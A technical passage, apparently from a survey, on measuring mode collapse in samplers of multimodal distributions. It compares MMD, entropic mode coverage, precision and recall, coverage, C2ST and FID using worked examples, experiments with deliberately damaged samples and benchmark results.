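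*MMD-FUSE* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) combines kernels into a single statistic, also without splitting the data. Blessing and colleagues built their MMD code on that paper's code. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) accounts for correlations between the kernels' scores and reports higher power than MMDAgg in one simulated comparison. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) still uses MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE as standard baselines. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that one bandwidth can be enough if the test tries several levels of regularisation instead, but recommends varying both in practice.

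All of these methods test whether two distributions differ, but evaluating a sampler also requires knowing how and by how much. No trained sampler is exact, so a good enough test will reject all of them once it has enough samples. A rejection alone does not show whether a sampler has lost 39 modes or spreads its samples slightly too widely. Distinguishing these faults requires the size of the score and a bandwidth chosen to detect a particular fault.

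### Accurate estimates and weak detection

Gretton and colleagues proved that the estimated MMD approaches the true one at a rate of 1/√n, with constants that do not depend on the dimension. For a kernel that never exceeds 1 and 2,000 samples per side, the error is below 0.18 with 95% probability by their bound. The corresponding worst-case rate for the 2-Wasserstein distance in d dimensions is n^(−1/d), so MMD appears to have a major advantage.

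Reddi and colleagues argue that people have read too much into the accuracy of MMD estimates. An accurate estimate helps only if the true value is large enough to distinguish from zero, and the true value can shrink as the dimension grows. They propose keeping the KL divergence between the two distributions fixed while adding dimensions, so that the problem stays equally hard in principle.

Consider two Gaussians of variance 1 whose means differ by 1 in a single coordinate. Their KL divergence is 0.5 in every dimension. If α is the median squared distance, about 2d, then MMD² is approximately 0.37/d for large d. The noise in the unbiased estimate falls more slowly, like 1/√d. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore ten times smaller in 1,000 dimensions than in 10, and the number of samples has to grow like √d to compensate. In Reddi and colleagues' simulations of this problem, power fell with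 dimension at every bandwidth they tried. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2014) proved that the power of the linear-time estimator approaches 1 if the number of samples grows faster than the dimension.

Earlier experiments had looked more encouraging, and Gretton and colleagues report a Gaussian example in which their test improved with dimension. Reddi and colleagues point out that such results depend on how the difference between the distributions grows with dimension. In one of the earlier experiments, the means differed in every coordinate, so each added dimension provided more evidence that the distributions differed.

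Worst-case differences are harder to detect than a shifted mean. For densities in d dimensions whose difference has smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives), the smallest difference that any test can reliably detect from n samples shrinks as n^(−2s/(4s+d)). MMDAgg achieves this rate up to a very slowly growing factor. With s = 2, halving the detectable difference takes about six times as many samples in two dimensions and about 23,000 times as many in 50.

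How much of this applies to mode collapse depends on how the modes differ. In the forty-mode example, the modes differ in every coordinate, so the distances between them grow with the median. κ stays near 0.63 in reasonably high dimensions, and B is no harder to detect. The loss of power affects errors like a small shift within each mode. The result is different if two equal modes are 10 units apart in one coordinate and identical in all the others. With a median bandwidth, κ is then about 0.56 in 10 dimensions and 0.018 in 1,000. A sampler that loses one of these modes would have an MMD of about 0.53 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. With 2,000 samples the missing mode is still easy to detect, but a reader can't tell from the score how severe the collapse is without knowing κ.

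### How it differs from transport

For a lost mode, the transport distance is roughly the missing mass times the squared distance it has to travel. MMD² is the sum of squared weight errors times κ, which cannot exceed 1 for a Gaussian kernel. The two measures can therefore rank losses differently. The transport distance is larger for losing 0.3% of the target at a distance of 100 than for losing one of two equal modes five standard deviations apart. MMD² is far larger for the second loss, at 0.5κ compared with 0.000018κ for the first.

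This makes MMD less sensitive to a few remote samples, but also nearly insensitive to modes with little weight. If a sampler omits a mode with 1% of the target's weight, that mode contributes only 0.0001κ. Gretton and colleagues mention Pearson's chi-squared statistic as the better choice for testing a sample against known category weights. It divides each squared error by the expected weight, so the same mode would contribute 0.01, but computing it requires knowing the modes and their weights.

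The score is bounded because the kernel is Gaussian. With a kernel based on ordinary Euclidean distance, MMD is equivalent to the energy distance, which keeps growing as modes move apart.

MMD is as sensitive as transport to the choice of units and to rotations. With a wide kernel, it also favors draws placed between modes, as transport does. If a sampler puts every draw at the average of the forty means, its MMD² at α = 53,300 is about 0.16, against 0.61 for A. With a narrower kernel, at α = 230, it is about 1.02, well above A's 0.63.

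## Counting modes: coverage scores

The ELBO, the EUBO, the transport distance and MMD all mix the effect of lost modes with that of other faults. If the modes are known, a more direct method is to sort the sampler's draws into modes and count them. This needs neither densities q(x) nor target samples. It also takes little computation. Sorting 2,000 draws into forty modes takes 80,000 evaluations of a component density, while computing the transport distance between two batches of that size starts with 4 million pairwise distances.

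### Assigning draws to modes

For a mixture target, Blessing and colleagues assign each draw to the component with the highest density at that point. If all components have the same width, this is the component with the nearest mean. If the widths differ, the rule can choose a more distant component. For example, if a peak at 0 has standard deviation 1 and a peak at 10 has standard deviation 3, a draw at −6 goes to the wide peak, even though the narrow peak is closer and lies between the draw and the wide peak.

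Xu uses a similar rule when only the position of each peak and the curvature of log γ there are known. The rule assigns each draw to the nearest peak, with distance measured in units of that peak's width. Xu first tried the shortcut of checking the sampler's density at each peak, but this rejected elongated modes that the sampler did cover.

Pictures have no formula for their components, so a trained classifier assigns samples to modes. Blessing and colleagues' digit and clothing targets are distributions defined by a normalizing flow fitted to small pictures. They train a classifier on samples from the target and treat its ten classes as the modes. *Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (2026) also treats ten digit classes as modes, using a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy.

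The third option is to divide the space by hand. Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié (2025), in *Improving the Evaluation of Samplers on Multi-Modal Targets*, define mode weights through regions S₁, …, S_K, one around each mode:

w_k = ∫ γ(x) dx over S_k = Z · π(S_k).

Each w_k is the normalising constant of the target restricted to one region. Only the ratios between them matter, so Z cancels, but finding the true weights can still be about as hard as finding Z. For a Gaussian mixture with separated components, the true weights are the mixture weights.

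### The scores

The simplest score is the number of modes that receive at least one draw. *Slithering Through Gaps* (2026) uses a version of this for discrete problems, the fraction of all possible states that the sampler has visited. Both scores ignore proportions. If 39 of the 40 modes get one draw each and the last gets the other 1,961, the count is still 40, although the missing mass is 0.96.

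Mode-weight error compares the share of draws in a mode, qⱼ, with its true weight, pⱼ. Grenioux and colleagues recommend it because it is easy to interpret and requires almost no extra computation. Their test target has two Gaussian components with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. They estimate the first weight 48 times, using 8,192 samples each time, and report the average absolute error and the standard deviation. The standard deviation means little by itself because a sampler stuck in one mode gives the same wrong estimate every time, so its standard deviation is zero.

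The score also depends on whether the estimate uses importance weights, as it does for some of the methods that Grenioux and colleagues compare. On the two-peak target, the sampler with a 5% share has a mode-weight error of 0.25 with raw draws, but almost none with weighted draws.

With many modes, one number can summarise all the errors. The total variation distance over modes is

½ Σⱼ |pⱼ − qⱼ|,

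which equals the missing mass.

Entropic mode coverage (EMC) is the entropy of the mode shares, divided by its largest possible value:

EMC = −Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ / log K.

A sampler that uses m of the K modes equally has an EMC of log m / log K. Raising K to the power of the EMC gives an effective number of modes, which is easier to interpret.

| Modes used equally, out of 40 | Missing mass | EMC |
|---|---|---|
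| 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 39 | 0.025 | 0.993 |
| 36 | 0.10 | 0.971 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.812 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.624 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0 |

### The printed formula

The EMC formula above is not the one that Blessing and colleagues print. Theirs is

EMC = E_q( H(p(ξ|x)) ),

where p(ξ|x) is the list of probabilities that the draw x belongs to each mode, and H is the entropy with logarithms to base K. This computes an entropy for each draw and then averages. But their assignment rule puts every draw wholly in one mode, and a certain assignment has zero entropy. The printed score is therefore 0 for every sampler, good or bad.

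If a sampler divides its draws evenly between two equal modes, each draw has the assignment (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both have entropy 0, so the average entropy is 0. The average assignment is (½, ½), which has entropy 1. Blessing and colleagues say that a value of 1 means a sampler reaches all modes with equal probability, but this is true only if one averages the assignments before computing the entropy.

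The printed formula still fails with soft assignments. In the forty-mode example, a draw's probability of belonging to any mode but its own is practically zero, so the entropies still vanish. Where they don't vanish, the formula measures the wrong thing, because a sampler that puts every draw exactly halfway between two equal peaks gets the maximum score of 1.

The published results clearly point to the averaged version. Blessing and colleagues report EMC values near 1 on the two-dimensional forty-mode target, which the printed formula cannot produce with their assignment rule. *Rethinking Losses for Diffusion Bridge Samplers* repeats the per-draw formula with highest-likelihood assignment, yet reports values from 0.49 to 0.998 on the 50-dimensional mixture. *Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* avoids the problem by pooling the class counts before computing the KL divergence between their histogram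 and a uniform one. That divergence is log K minus the histogram's entropy, so it contains the same information as the averaged EMC.

### Unequal modes

EMC is highest when a sampler draws equally often from every mode, so a sampler that correctly reproduces unequal mode weights scores below the maximum. On the two-peak target, a perfect sampler has an EMC of 0.88, while one that divides its draws equally between the peaks has an EMC of 1 despite a missing mass of 0.2.

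For such targets, Blessing and colleagues propose the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the sampler's mode probabilities and the true ones. It averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint:

JS(q, p) = ½ KL(q ‖ (q+p)/2) + ½ KL(p ‖ (q+p)/2).

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical weights to 1 for no overlap. The formula as printed again averages over single draws. Comparing each draw's assignment with the true weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.27 for the perfect sampler and 0.17 for the sampler that never leaves the left peak. Lower scores are better, so this version ranks the collapsed sampler above the perfect one. Comparing each sampler's pooled shares with the true weights instead gives 0 for the perfect sampler, 0.085 for the sampler with 5% of its draws in the right peak, and 0.17 for the collapsed one.

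### What the three faulty samplers score

| | A: one mode | B: 39 modes | C: all modes, too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes hit | 1 | 39 | 40 |
| Largest mode-weight error | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Total variation (missing mass) | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0 |
| EMC | 0 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.92 | 0.013 | 0 |

All of these scores rank the samplers correctly, and none counts C's excess width as a lost mode. But B's EMC of 0.993 looks almost perfect. It is also ambiguous, because a sampler that over-weights half the modes by 22% and under-weights the other half by 22% has the same EMC but a missing mass of 0.11, more than four times B's.

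Any EMC above 0.993 guarantees that all forty modes received draws, because a distribution over 39 modes has entropy of at most log 39. The better samplers in *Rethinking Losses* score 0.996 to 0.998, so they reached every mode. A score below 0.993 could come from either a lost mode or uneven weights, which can only be distinguished by checking the individual counts.

### How many draws it takes

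Those values describe the exact distributions. In a batch of 2,000 draws, B puts none in its missing mode. A perfect sampler would put about 50 there, and its chance of putting none is (39/40)^2000, or about 10⁻²², so the count is enough to show that B misses the mode.

The summed error is far less decisive. Random variation in the counts gives even a perfect sampler an estimated missing mass of about 0.056, with a standard deviation of 0.007 between batches. B's estimate would be about 0.068, less than two standard deviations higher. For K equal modes and n draws, a perfect sampler's estimate is roughly 0.4 · √(K/n), as long as each mode gets more than a few draws. Random variation shifts EMC much less. With 2,000 draws, a perfect sampler would score about 0.997 and B about 0.991, and each score would vary by less than 0.001.

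Counting can't reliably detect the loss of very small modes, because even a perfect sampler may miss them by chance. In n samples, it misses a mode of weight p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). An empty mode is therefore evidence of a fault at the 5% level only if p is at least about 3/n. Checking forty modes at once gives more chances of a false alarm, so p must then be at least about 6.7/n.

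| Draws | Smallest detectable mode, checking one | Checking forty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.67% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.33% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 0.082% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.007% |

Detecting that a mode has the wrong weight takes more draws than detecting that it is missing. If a mode receives half its proper share of draws, the shortfall reaches two standard deviations only when the expected count is 16 or more. With 2,000 draws, that requires a mode weight of at least 0.8%.

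### When the list of modes is wrong

A coverage score is only as good as its list of modes. Suppose someone groups the forty modes into ten classes of four, and a sampler keeps one mode from each class. It covers all ten classes, with an EMC of 1 and zero missing mass over classes, but it has lost 75% of the target. The same problem can arise when a classifier defines the classes, because one digit can be written in several distinct ways. Very fine classes can make a good sampler look bad. With 1,000 equal modes and 2,000 draws, a perfect sampler would have an estimated missing mass of about 0.27.

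Xu shows that leaving modes off the list can make the estimate of missing mass too high or too low. Suppose three modes have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the sampler's shares are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The missing mass is 0.2. If the list contains only the first two modes, draws from the third are counted under the second, and the true weights rescale to 0.571 and 0.429. The estimated missing mass is then 0.371. If instead a target has two equal modes, and both the list and the sampler contain only the first, the estimate is zero, but the true missing mass is 0.5.

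### Credit for bad samples

Mode counts don't measure how samples are distributed within a mode. C gets perfect marks on every score so far, but so does a sampler that puts every draw exactly on one of the forty means, with an equal share on each.

Draws outside all the modes also count toward the score, since every point has a highest-density component and a classifier assigns every picture a class. On the forty-mode target, the wide Gaussian with a standard deviation of 40 has an EMC close to 1 for this reason. Blessing and colleagues report each method's EMC when its ELBO is highest, because a wide starting distribution inflates the score. This doesn't solve the problem when a classifier assigns the modes. On the clothing target, six diffusion samplers had EMCs of 0.61 or 0.62, equivalent to about four equally common classes, yet Blessing and colleagues found that every method on this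 target either collapsed or produced poor pictures.

One fix is to reject draws that lie too far from their mode. In the forty-mode example, 99.9% of true samples fall within 9.3 units of their own mean. A cutoff at that distance would reject practically every draw from the wide Gaussian and about 42% of C's. Reporting the rejected share separately prevents readers from mistaking C's excess width for missing mass.

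### Precision and recall

Image researchers face a similar problem without a list of modes, but they do have true samples. In 2018, Sajjadi and colleagues proposed describing a generator by a curve instead of one score. One version of their method pools both sets of samples, clusters them, and treats the clusters as modes. For every positive number λ, it calculates

precision = Σⱼ min(λpⱼ, qⱼ) and recall = Σⱼ min(pⱼ, qⱼ/λ).

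Precision measures how much of the sampler's output belongs to the target, and recall measures how much of the target the sampler covers. At λ = 1, both equal one minus the missing mass, measured over clusters. As λ approaches zero, recall approaches one minus the support loss, so the curve separates the two kinds of loss. But one cluster can still contain several modes. With 20 clusters for 40 modes, B's missing mode would probably share a cluster with one that B covers.

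Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced the clusters with nearest neighbours in 2019. Their recall works as follows:

1. Take a batch of draws from the sampler and a batch of target samples. For images, first convert each picture into a list of features with a pretrained network.
2. For each draw, find the distance to its k-th nearest fellow draw, commonly with k = 3.
3. Place a ball with that radius around the draw. All the balls together approximate the region that the sampler covers.
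4. Recall is the fraction of target samples that lie in at least one ball.

Precision swaps the roles, with balls around the target samples and a count of the draws inside them.

A single stray draw can inflate this recall. Sampler A covers one mode of forty, so its recall is normally at most 0.025. If we add one draw at the origin, its third-nearest neighbour is in A's mode, about 163 units away. The ball around the new draw has that radius and contains roughly half of the other modes, which raises recall to about 0.5.

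Naeem and colleagues proposed coverage in 2020 to avoid such failures. It places the balls around the target samples instead:

1. For each target sample, find the distance to its k-th nearest fellow target sample, commonly with k = 5.
2. Place a ball with that radius around the target sample.
3. Coverage is the fraction of these balls that contain at least one of the sampler's draws.

The stray draw at the origin is in none of the balls, so A's coverage stays at 0.025. The companion measure, density, is the number of target balls that contain each draw, divided by k and averaged over the draws. It replaces precision and can exceed 1.

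These measures don't need a list of the modes, but they do need target samples and about as many pairwise distances as MMD. A perfect sampler's score also has its own baseline under each measure. With equal batches and k = 5, a target ball contains no draw only if the five points nearest its centre in the pooled set all come from the target. For a perfect sampler, the chance of this is about 1 in 32, so its expected coverage is 0.97.

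The table gives rough estimates for the forty-mode example, calculated in the original coordinates with 2,000 samples per side.

| | Perfect sampler | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (k = 3) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | below 0.1 |
| Recall (k = 3) | 0.7 | at most 0.025 | 0.7 | nearly 1 |
| Density (k = 5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Coverage (k = 5) | 0.97 | 0.025 | 0.95 | 0.2 |

C scores higher on recall than the perfect sampler. In 50 dimensions, with only about 50 samples per mode, many target samples lie too far out to fall inside any ball around the perfect sampler's draws. C's draws are more spread out, so their balls are larger and contain nearly all the target samples.

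Coverage has the opposite problem. The ball around a typical target sample has a squared radius of about 78, while the average squared distance from that sample to C's draws in the same mode is about 135. Most balls therefore contain none of C's draws, even though C reaches every mode with the right weight. A sampler that dropped 20 of the 40 modes and copied the others exactly would have a coverage of about 0.5, more than twice C's.

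## Experiments that damage samples on purpose

When a trained sampler gets a bad score, either the sampler or the measure could be at fault. To tell which, researchers can take correct samples from a known distribution, remove or thin some modes by a chosen amount, and compute each measure on the result. They know how much mass is missing, so any disagreement comes from the measure. For this reason, *How Geometry Shapes Generative Model Evaluation on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) compares distances on curved spaces under controlled changes to the target before applying them to trained models.

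Such experiments show which faults a measure responds to, how strongly it responds, and how many samples it needs. They can't show how often trained samplers have those faults, because the experimenter chose which faults to introduce. Most of them also introduce one fault at a time, whereas a trained sampler can have missing modes, wrong mode weights and wrong mode widths at once.

### Tilted mode weights

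Xu built samplers that copy the target exactly within each mode but give mode j a weight proportional to pⱼ^τ. With τ = 1 the sampler matches the target, with τ = 0 it visits all modes equally often, and with τ above 1 it gives the heavy modes even more weight than the target does. These tilted samplers misallocate weight but lose no support. A second family, the mixed samplers, also drops the lightest quarter of the modes.

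Both targets have 16 dimensions. One is a mixture of eight Gaussians. The other, Many-Well, has 32 modes because five of its coordinates each have a deep and a shallow well. The normaliser gap in the table is one minus the ratio of the sampler's mean importance weight to the true Z, and in theory it equals the support loss.

| Target | Sampler | Support loss | Weight misallocation | Reverse ESS | Normaliser gap |
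|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians | tilted, τ = 0 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.843 | 0.003 |
| Gaussians | tilted, τ = 2 | 0 | 0.137 | 0.843 | −0.002 |
| Gaussians | mixed, τ = 1 | 0.104 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.104 |
| Gaussians | mixed, τ = 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.010 | 0.984 | 0.104 |
| Gaussians | mixed, τ = 0 | 0.104 | 0.059 | 0.937 | 0.104 |
| Many-Well | tilted, τ = 0 | 0 | 0.637 | 0.144 | 0.005 |
| Many-Well | tilted, τ = 2 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.160 | −0.010 |
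| Many-Well | tilted, τ = 3 | 0 | 0.540 | 0.013 | −0.037 |

The gap behaves as the theory predicts. It stays within 0.037 of zero for all twelve tilted samplers, even when the sampler misallocates 64% of the mass. On the Gaussian mixture, the gap is 0.104 whenever the support loss is 0.104, no matter how much mass the sampler misallocates.

That accuracy depends on knowing Z. When Xu replaced the true Z with an estimate from sequential Monte Carlo, the three readings of 0.104 fell to 0.058, 0.060 and 0.064. On Many-Well, where the lightest quarter of the modes holds 0.8% of the mass, the estimated gap was zero.

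The reverse ESS does respond to misallocation, but it doesn't rank these samplers by missing mass. For a sampler that is exact within each mode,

reverse ESS = 1 / Σⱼ (pⱼ²/qⱼ).

With K modes, setting τ = 0 gives every qⱼ the value 1/K, so the sum is K Σⱼ pⱼ². Setting τ = 2 gives qⱼ = pⱼ²/Σᵢ pᵢ², and the sum is again K Σⱼ pⱼ². The two samplers therefore always have the same exact ESS, although on Many-Well one misses 64% of the mass and the other 42%.

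Under this formula, ESS falls most when a sampler makes a mode very rare. The Many-Well sampler with τ = 3 therefore has a far lower ESS than the one with τ = 0, even though it misses less mass. The measured ESS for τ = 3 is 0.013, but the exact value, calculated from the Many-Well energy, is about 0.0005. The measured value is too high because the lightest mode should receive only about one draw in 10¹¹, so it never appeared in the batch.

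Xu designed these samplers to test a method that searches for the modes directly, and its estimates were within 0.007 of the true missing mass in all eighteen cases. Such tests are valid only if the samplers are damaged in the way the experimenter intended. Xu also tried the construction on a rotated and stretched Many-Well target, where the modes no longer line up with the coordinates, but excluded those runs because the sampler that was supposed to be perfect had an ESS of 10⁻⁴.

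### The classifier two-sample test

The classifier two-sample test (C2ST) compares two sets of samples by training a classifier to tell them apart and reporting its accuracy on samples it hasn't seen. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the classifier separates the sets perfectly. The test needs target samples but no densities or list of modes.

The best possible classifier assigns each point to whichever distribution has the higher density there. Its accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any region. If a sampler gets the shape of every mode right and the modes are well separated, TV equals the missing mass.

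In the forty-mode example, the best accuracy is therefore 0.99 for sampler A and 0.5125 for sampler B. For sampler C, which has lost no mode, the best accuracy is about 0.90, because a classifier can recognise most of its draws by their distance from the nearest mean. With 2,000 samples per side, chance moves the measured accuracy by about 0.008, so even a perfect classifier's accuracy on B would be hard to distinguish from 0.5.

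Real classifiers are less accurate than the optimal one, which makes the sampler look better than it is. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to samples from a mixture, a case where the best possible accuracy is 0.65. Their neural network scored about 0.5, which is chance level, when it had too few samples or hidden units. A researcher can therefore get a good C2ST score by training the classifier poorly.

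In high dimensions the score has the opposite problem, because it saturates even when the error in each coordinate is small. If a sampler's mean is wrong by a quarter of a standard deviation in every coordinate, the best possible classifier accuracy is 0.55 in one dimension, 0.89 in 100 and nearly 1 in 1,000. Bischoff and colleagues found the same saturation with images of the handwritten digit 1. A single Gaussian and a mixture of 20 Gaussians both scored 1.0, although the mixture's images looked better.

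### Sample size and dimension

Bischoff and colleagues compared C2ST with sliced Wasserstein and MMD on several artificial problems, using between 50 and 4,000 samples per set. On one of these, the two-dimensional mixture, all three measures failed with 50 samples but settled by 1,000. At 50 samples, C2ST gave about 0.5 for both a correct set and the wrong one, indicating no difference in either case, whereas sliced Wasserstein and MMD gave clearly positive distances for both.

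Bischoff and colleagues then compared standard Gaussians in 5 to 1,000 dimensions with copies whose first coordinate was shifted by one standard deviation. With 10,000 samples, only C2ST still separated the two sets in the highest dimensions. The best possible accuracy is 0.69 in any number of dimensions, because a classifier can learn to use only the shifted coordinate. Sliced Wasserstein relies on random projections, and in d dimensions the average squared shift along a random line is only 1/d. It performed much better when every coordinate was shifted. The MMD result is less informative because they used the same bandwidth regardless of the number of dimensions.

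C2ST was also by far the slowest. The whole dimension experiment took about 1.5 seconds for sliced Wasserstein, 80 seconds for MMD and 1,500 seconds for C2ST.

Bischoff and colleagues also tested which faults each measure penalises least. They trained a single Gaussian, which can't represent two modes, to minimise each distance to a two-mode target. The Gaussian trained with sliced Wasserstein distance spread over both modes and the empty space between them, while those trained with MMD or C2ST concentrated on the larger mode.

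### Removing image classes

For images, Bischoff and colleagues added the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It converts each picture into 2,048 features with a network trained to classify photographs, fits one Gaussian to each set of features, and computes the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the Gaussians:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each set. Any two distributions with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero, no matter how many of the other's modes one of them lacks.

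In one experiment, mode loss was imitated by having a diffusion model generate pictures from only some of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These pictures were compared with the full test set. In the control, pictures were removed at random from all classes. All four distances were clearly worse than in the control when few classes remained, but about as good once the generator covered 800 classes. Losing a fifth of the classes had little visible effect, even though the network used to compute the distances was trained on these classes and should be unusually sensitive to their loss. One likely reason is that generated pictures already differ from photographs, which raises the distances even when no class is missing.

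FID failed a simpler test with real photographs. It gave a larger distance between two sets of non-dog pictures than between dog and non-dog pictures. The other three distances ranked the two comparisons correctly.

The choice of distance also changed the ranking of nine trained image generators. FID, MMD with a polynomial kernel and C2ST with a neural network ranked GENIE, a diffusion model, first. Sliced Wasserstein, MMD with a Gaussian or linear kernel and C2ST with a nearest-neighbour classifier ranked a consistency model, which is built to generate images in very few steps, above it. Midjourney, a commercial text-to-image system, came fourth by FID and last by the neural-network C2ST. Nobody knows the correct ranking, so this comparison can't show which distance is right.

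### Lost modes that leave the mean unchanged

A distance can detect a lost mode for an incidental reason. In *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) tested this on music, audio and image features, with 780 samples per side. They grouped the samples into ten clusters and removed half of the largest one. MMD detected the loss with two standard kernels, a Gaussian with the median bandwidth and a cubic polynomial.

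However, removing part of a cluster also moves the overall mean. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski shifted the damaged sample back to its original mean, both kernels detected the loss in at most 8% of runs on music and audio, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The researchers also halved the cluster whose removal moves the mean least, and no measure they tried detected this reliably, including MMDAgg, which combines many bandwidths.

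This result is worse than the forty-mode example would suggest. Clusters in real features probably aren't separated by empty space, so removing half of a cluster leaves many similar points nearby.

The experimenter has to replace the removed points to keep the sample size constant, and the choice of replacements can cause false detections. Drawing the replacements from the remaining points creates duplicates, which both MMDAgg and a narrow Gaussian kernel detected in every run, even when no mode was damaged. With fresh replacements, MMDAgg's detection rate ranged from 0 of 20 runs on one set of audio features to 50 of 50 on another.

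Radzikowski and Modrzejewski caution that their changes do not simulate specific generator failures. When they compared ten trained models and datasets with reference data, both standard kernels detected a difference every time. Trained models differ from their data in so many ways that a rejection does little to show whether they have lost a mode.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) compared these four measures in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, using an equal mixture of ten Gaussians in 64 dimensions. They damaged the samples either by removing modes one at a time, or by removing some samples from nine modes together and replacing them with samples from the tenth.

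Recall and coverage both fell when modes disappeared one at a time. When nine modes thinned together, recall hardly changed until the tenth mode had 90% of the draws and the missing mass was already 0.8. The same happened with handwritten digits. The remaining draws in a thinned mode are further apart, so the balls that recall places around them grow and still contain most of the target samples.

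Coverage fell gradually, but it still reads too high. Suppose a mode receives a fraction t of the draws it should have. By the formula that Naeem and colleagues derived for correct samplers, applied within that mode, the expected coverage with balls that reach the k-th nearest neighbour is

1 − (1 + t)^(−k).

With the usual k = 5, this gives:

| Draws received, as a share of the correct number | Coverage within the mode |
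|---|---|
| 100% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.38 |
| 0% | 0 |

When one of the ten modes has 90% of the draws, coverage is about 0.47, although the sampler has kept only 20% of the target's mass.

*CADMA* (2026) measures this error directly. It moves samples from six modes of a seven-mode mixture into the seventh, so the correct score falls steadily from 1 to 1/7. Coverage was off by 0.204 on average, close to the 0.23 that the formula above predicts, and recall was off by 0.206.

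The paper's own measure pairs each target sample with at most one nearby draw and reports the share of target samples that are paired. If a mode has half the draws it should, only about half of its target samples can be paired. Over four tests, two with Gaussians and two with photographs, the measure's error averaged 0.027. The error of Clipped Coverage, an existing measure that adjusts coverage to fall in a straight line under this kind of damage, averaged 0.035. Both measures still need target samples, and the tests favour them over older measures because both were designed for gradual thinning.

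### Pass or fail

Papers that propose a new measure usually include tests that the measure passes. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, collected such tests from many papers, added some of their own, and ran them on twelve measures. Six are measures of fidelity (how realistic the samples are) and six of diversity (how much of the target they cover). Each test has a fixed pass rule, which a program applies to averages over ten runs. Most tests use 1,000 samples on each side of the comparison.

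The table shows whether five of these measures changed in the right direction. Probabilistic recall replaces the hard edge of each ball used in recall with a probability that falls off with distance.

| Change to the samples | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage | Probabilistic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove modes one at a time | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Thin nine of ten modes together | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
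| Add missing modes, then invented ones | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Replace two modes with one wide Gaussian | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Shift a Gaussian, with one outlier present | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Widen or narrow a Gaussian | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Shift one coordinate among many | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |

To pass either of the first two tests, precision and density must stay constant, because every remaining draw is still realistic. Precision passes both tests, but density passes only the first. When either measure passes, it therefore does not detect the lost mode. All six diversity measures failed the wide-Gaussian test, which covers 1, 8 and 64 dimensions.

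Räisä and colleagues conclude that all current measures of this kind are flawed and that none can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. They accept that their distributions are toy examples, but argue that a measure that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones.

Some of the failures depend on the pass rule. In the third test, the target has five modes, and the sampler eventually divides its draws among those five and five invented ones. Räisä and colleagues require diversity to stay high because the sampler still reaches every real mode. *GICDM* (2026), which reran the tests, accepts a fall in coverage. A fall is correct for measuring missing mass, because each real mode gets half the draws it should, so the missing mass is 0.5. By the formula above, coverage falls from 0.97 to about 0.87, a drop of about 0.1, which is the most the original rule allows.

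A measure can also pass a test without tracking the damage accurately. Räisä and colleagues recommend probabilistic recall, along with two precision measures, for detecting lost and invented modes. It passed all three tests that drop modes, but when nine modes thin together, it has to fall by only 0.1 by the time the damage is 95% complete to pass. In *CADMA*'s seven-mode test, which compares the score with the correct value at every step, probabilistic recall had an average error of 0.255, the largest of the nine measures.

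## Benchmarks of samplers on targets with known answers

Benchmarks compare measures on trained samplers, using targets for which true samples, log Z and usually the modes are available. Experiments on damaged samples, by contrast, show how a measure responds to one chosen fault.

*Beyond ELBOs* set the pattern for these comparisons. Blessing and colleagues evaluated each training run 100 times with 2,000 samples. They smoothed the scores with a running average over five evaluations, took the best value of each score separately, and averaged these best values over four random seeds.

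The table gives some of their results on the 50-dimensional forty-mode target. The mean-field method fits a single Gaussian. The Gaussian-mixture method starts with ten components and can add or remove some. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is annealed Monte Carlo with resampling, which copies points with large weights and drops points with small ones. The other four are diffusion samplers: the path integral sampler (PIS), the denoising diffusion sampler (DDS), the time-reversed diffusion sampler (DIS) and Monte Carlo diffusion (MCD).

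| | ELBO (log Z = 0) | EUBO | Squared 2-Wasserstein | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field Gaussian | −3.69 | 164 | 39,360 | 0.209 |
| Gaussian mixture | −1.72 | 240 | 32,005 | 0.203 |
| SMC | −877 | 162 | 46,351 | 0.631 |
| PIS | −16.9 | 3,626 | 10,495 | 0.083 |
| DDS | −13.3 | 292 | 5,551 | 0.046 |
| DIS | −181 | 546 | 3,045 | 0.034 |
| MCD | −185 | 43.7 | 5,026 | 0.043 |

According to EMC, the diffusion samplers kept the modes and the other three methods did not. Both distances give the same split, but the ELBO does not, because its two highest values belong to collapsed samplers.

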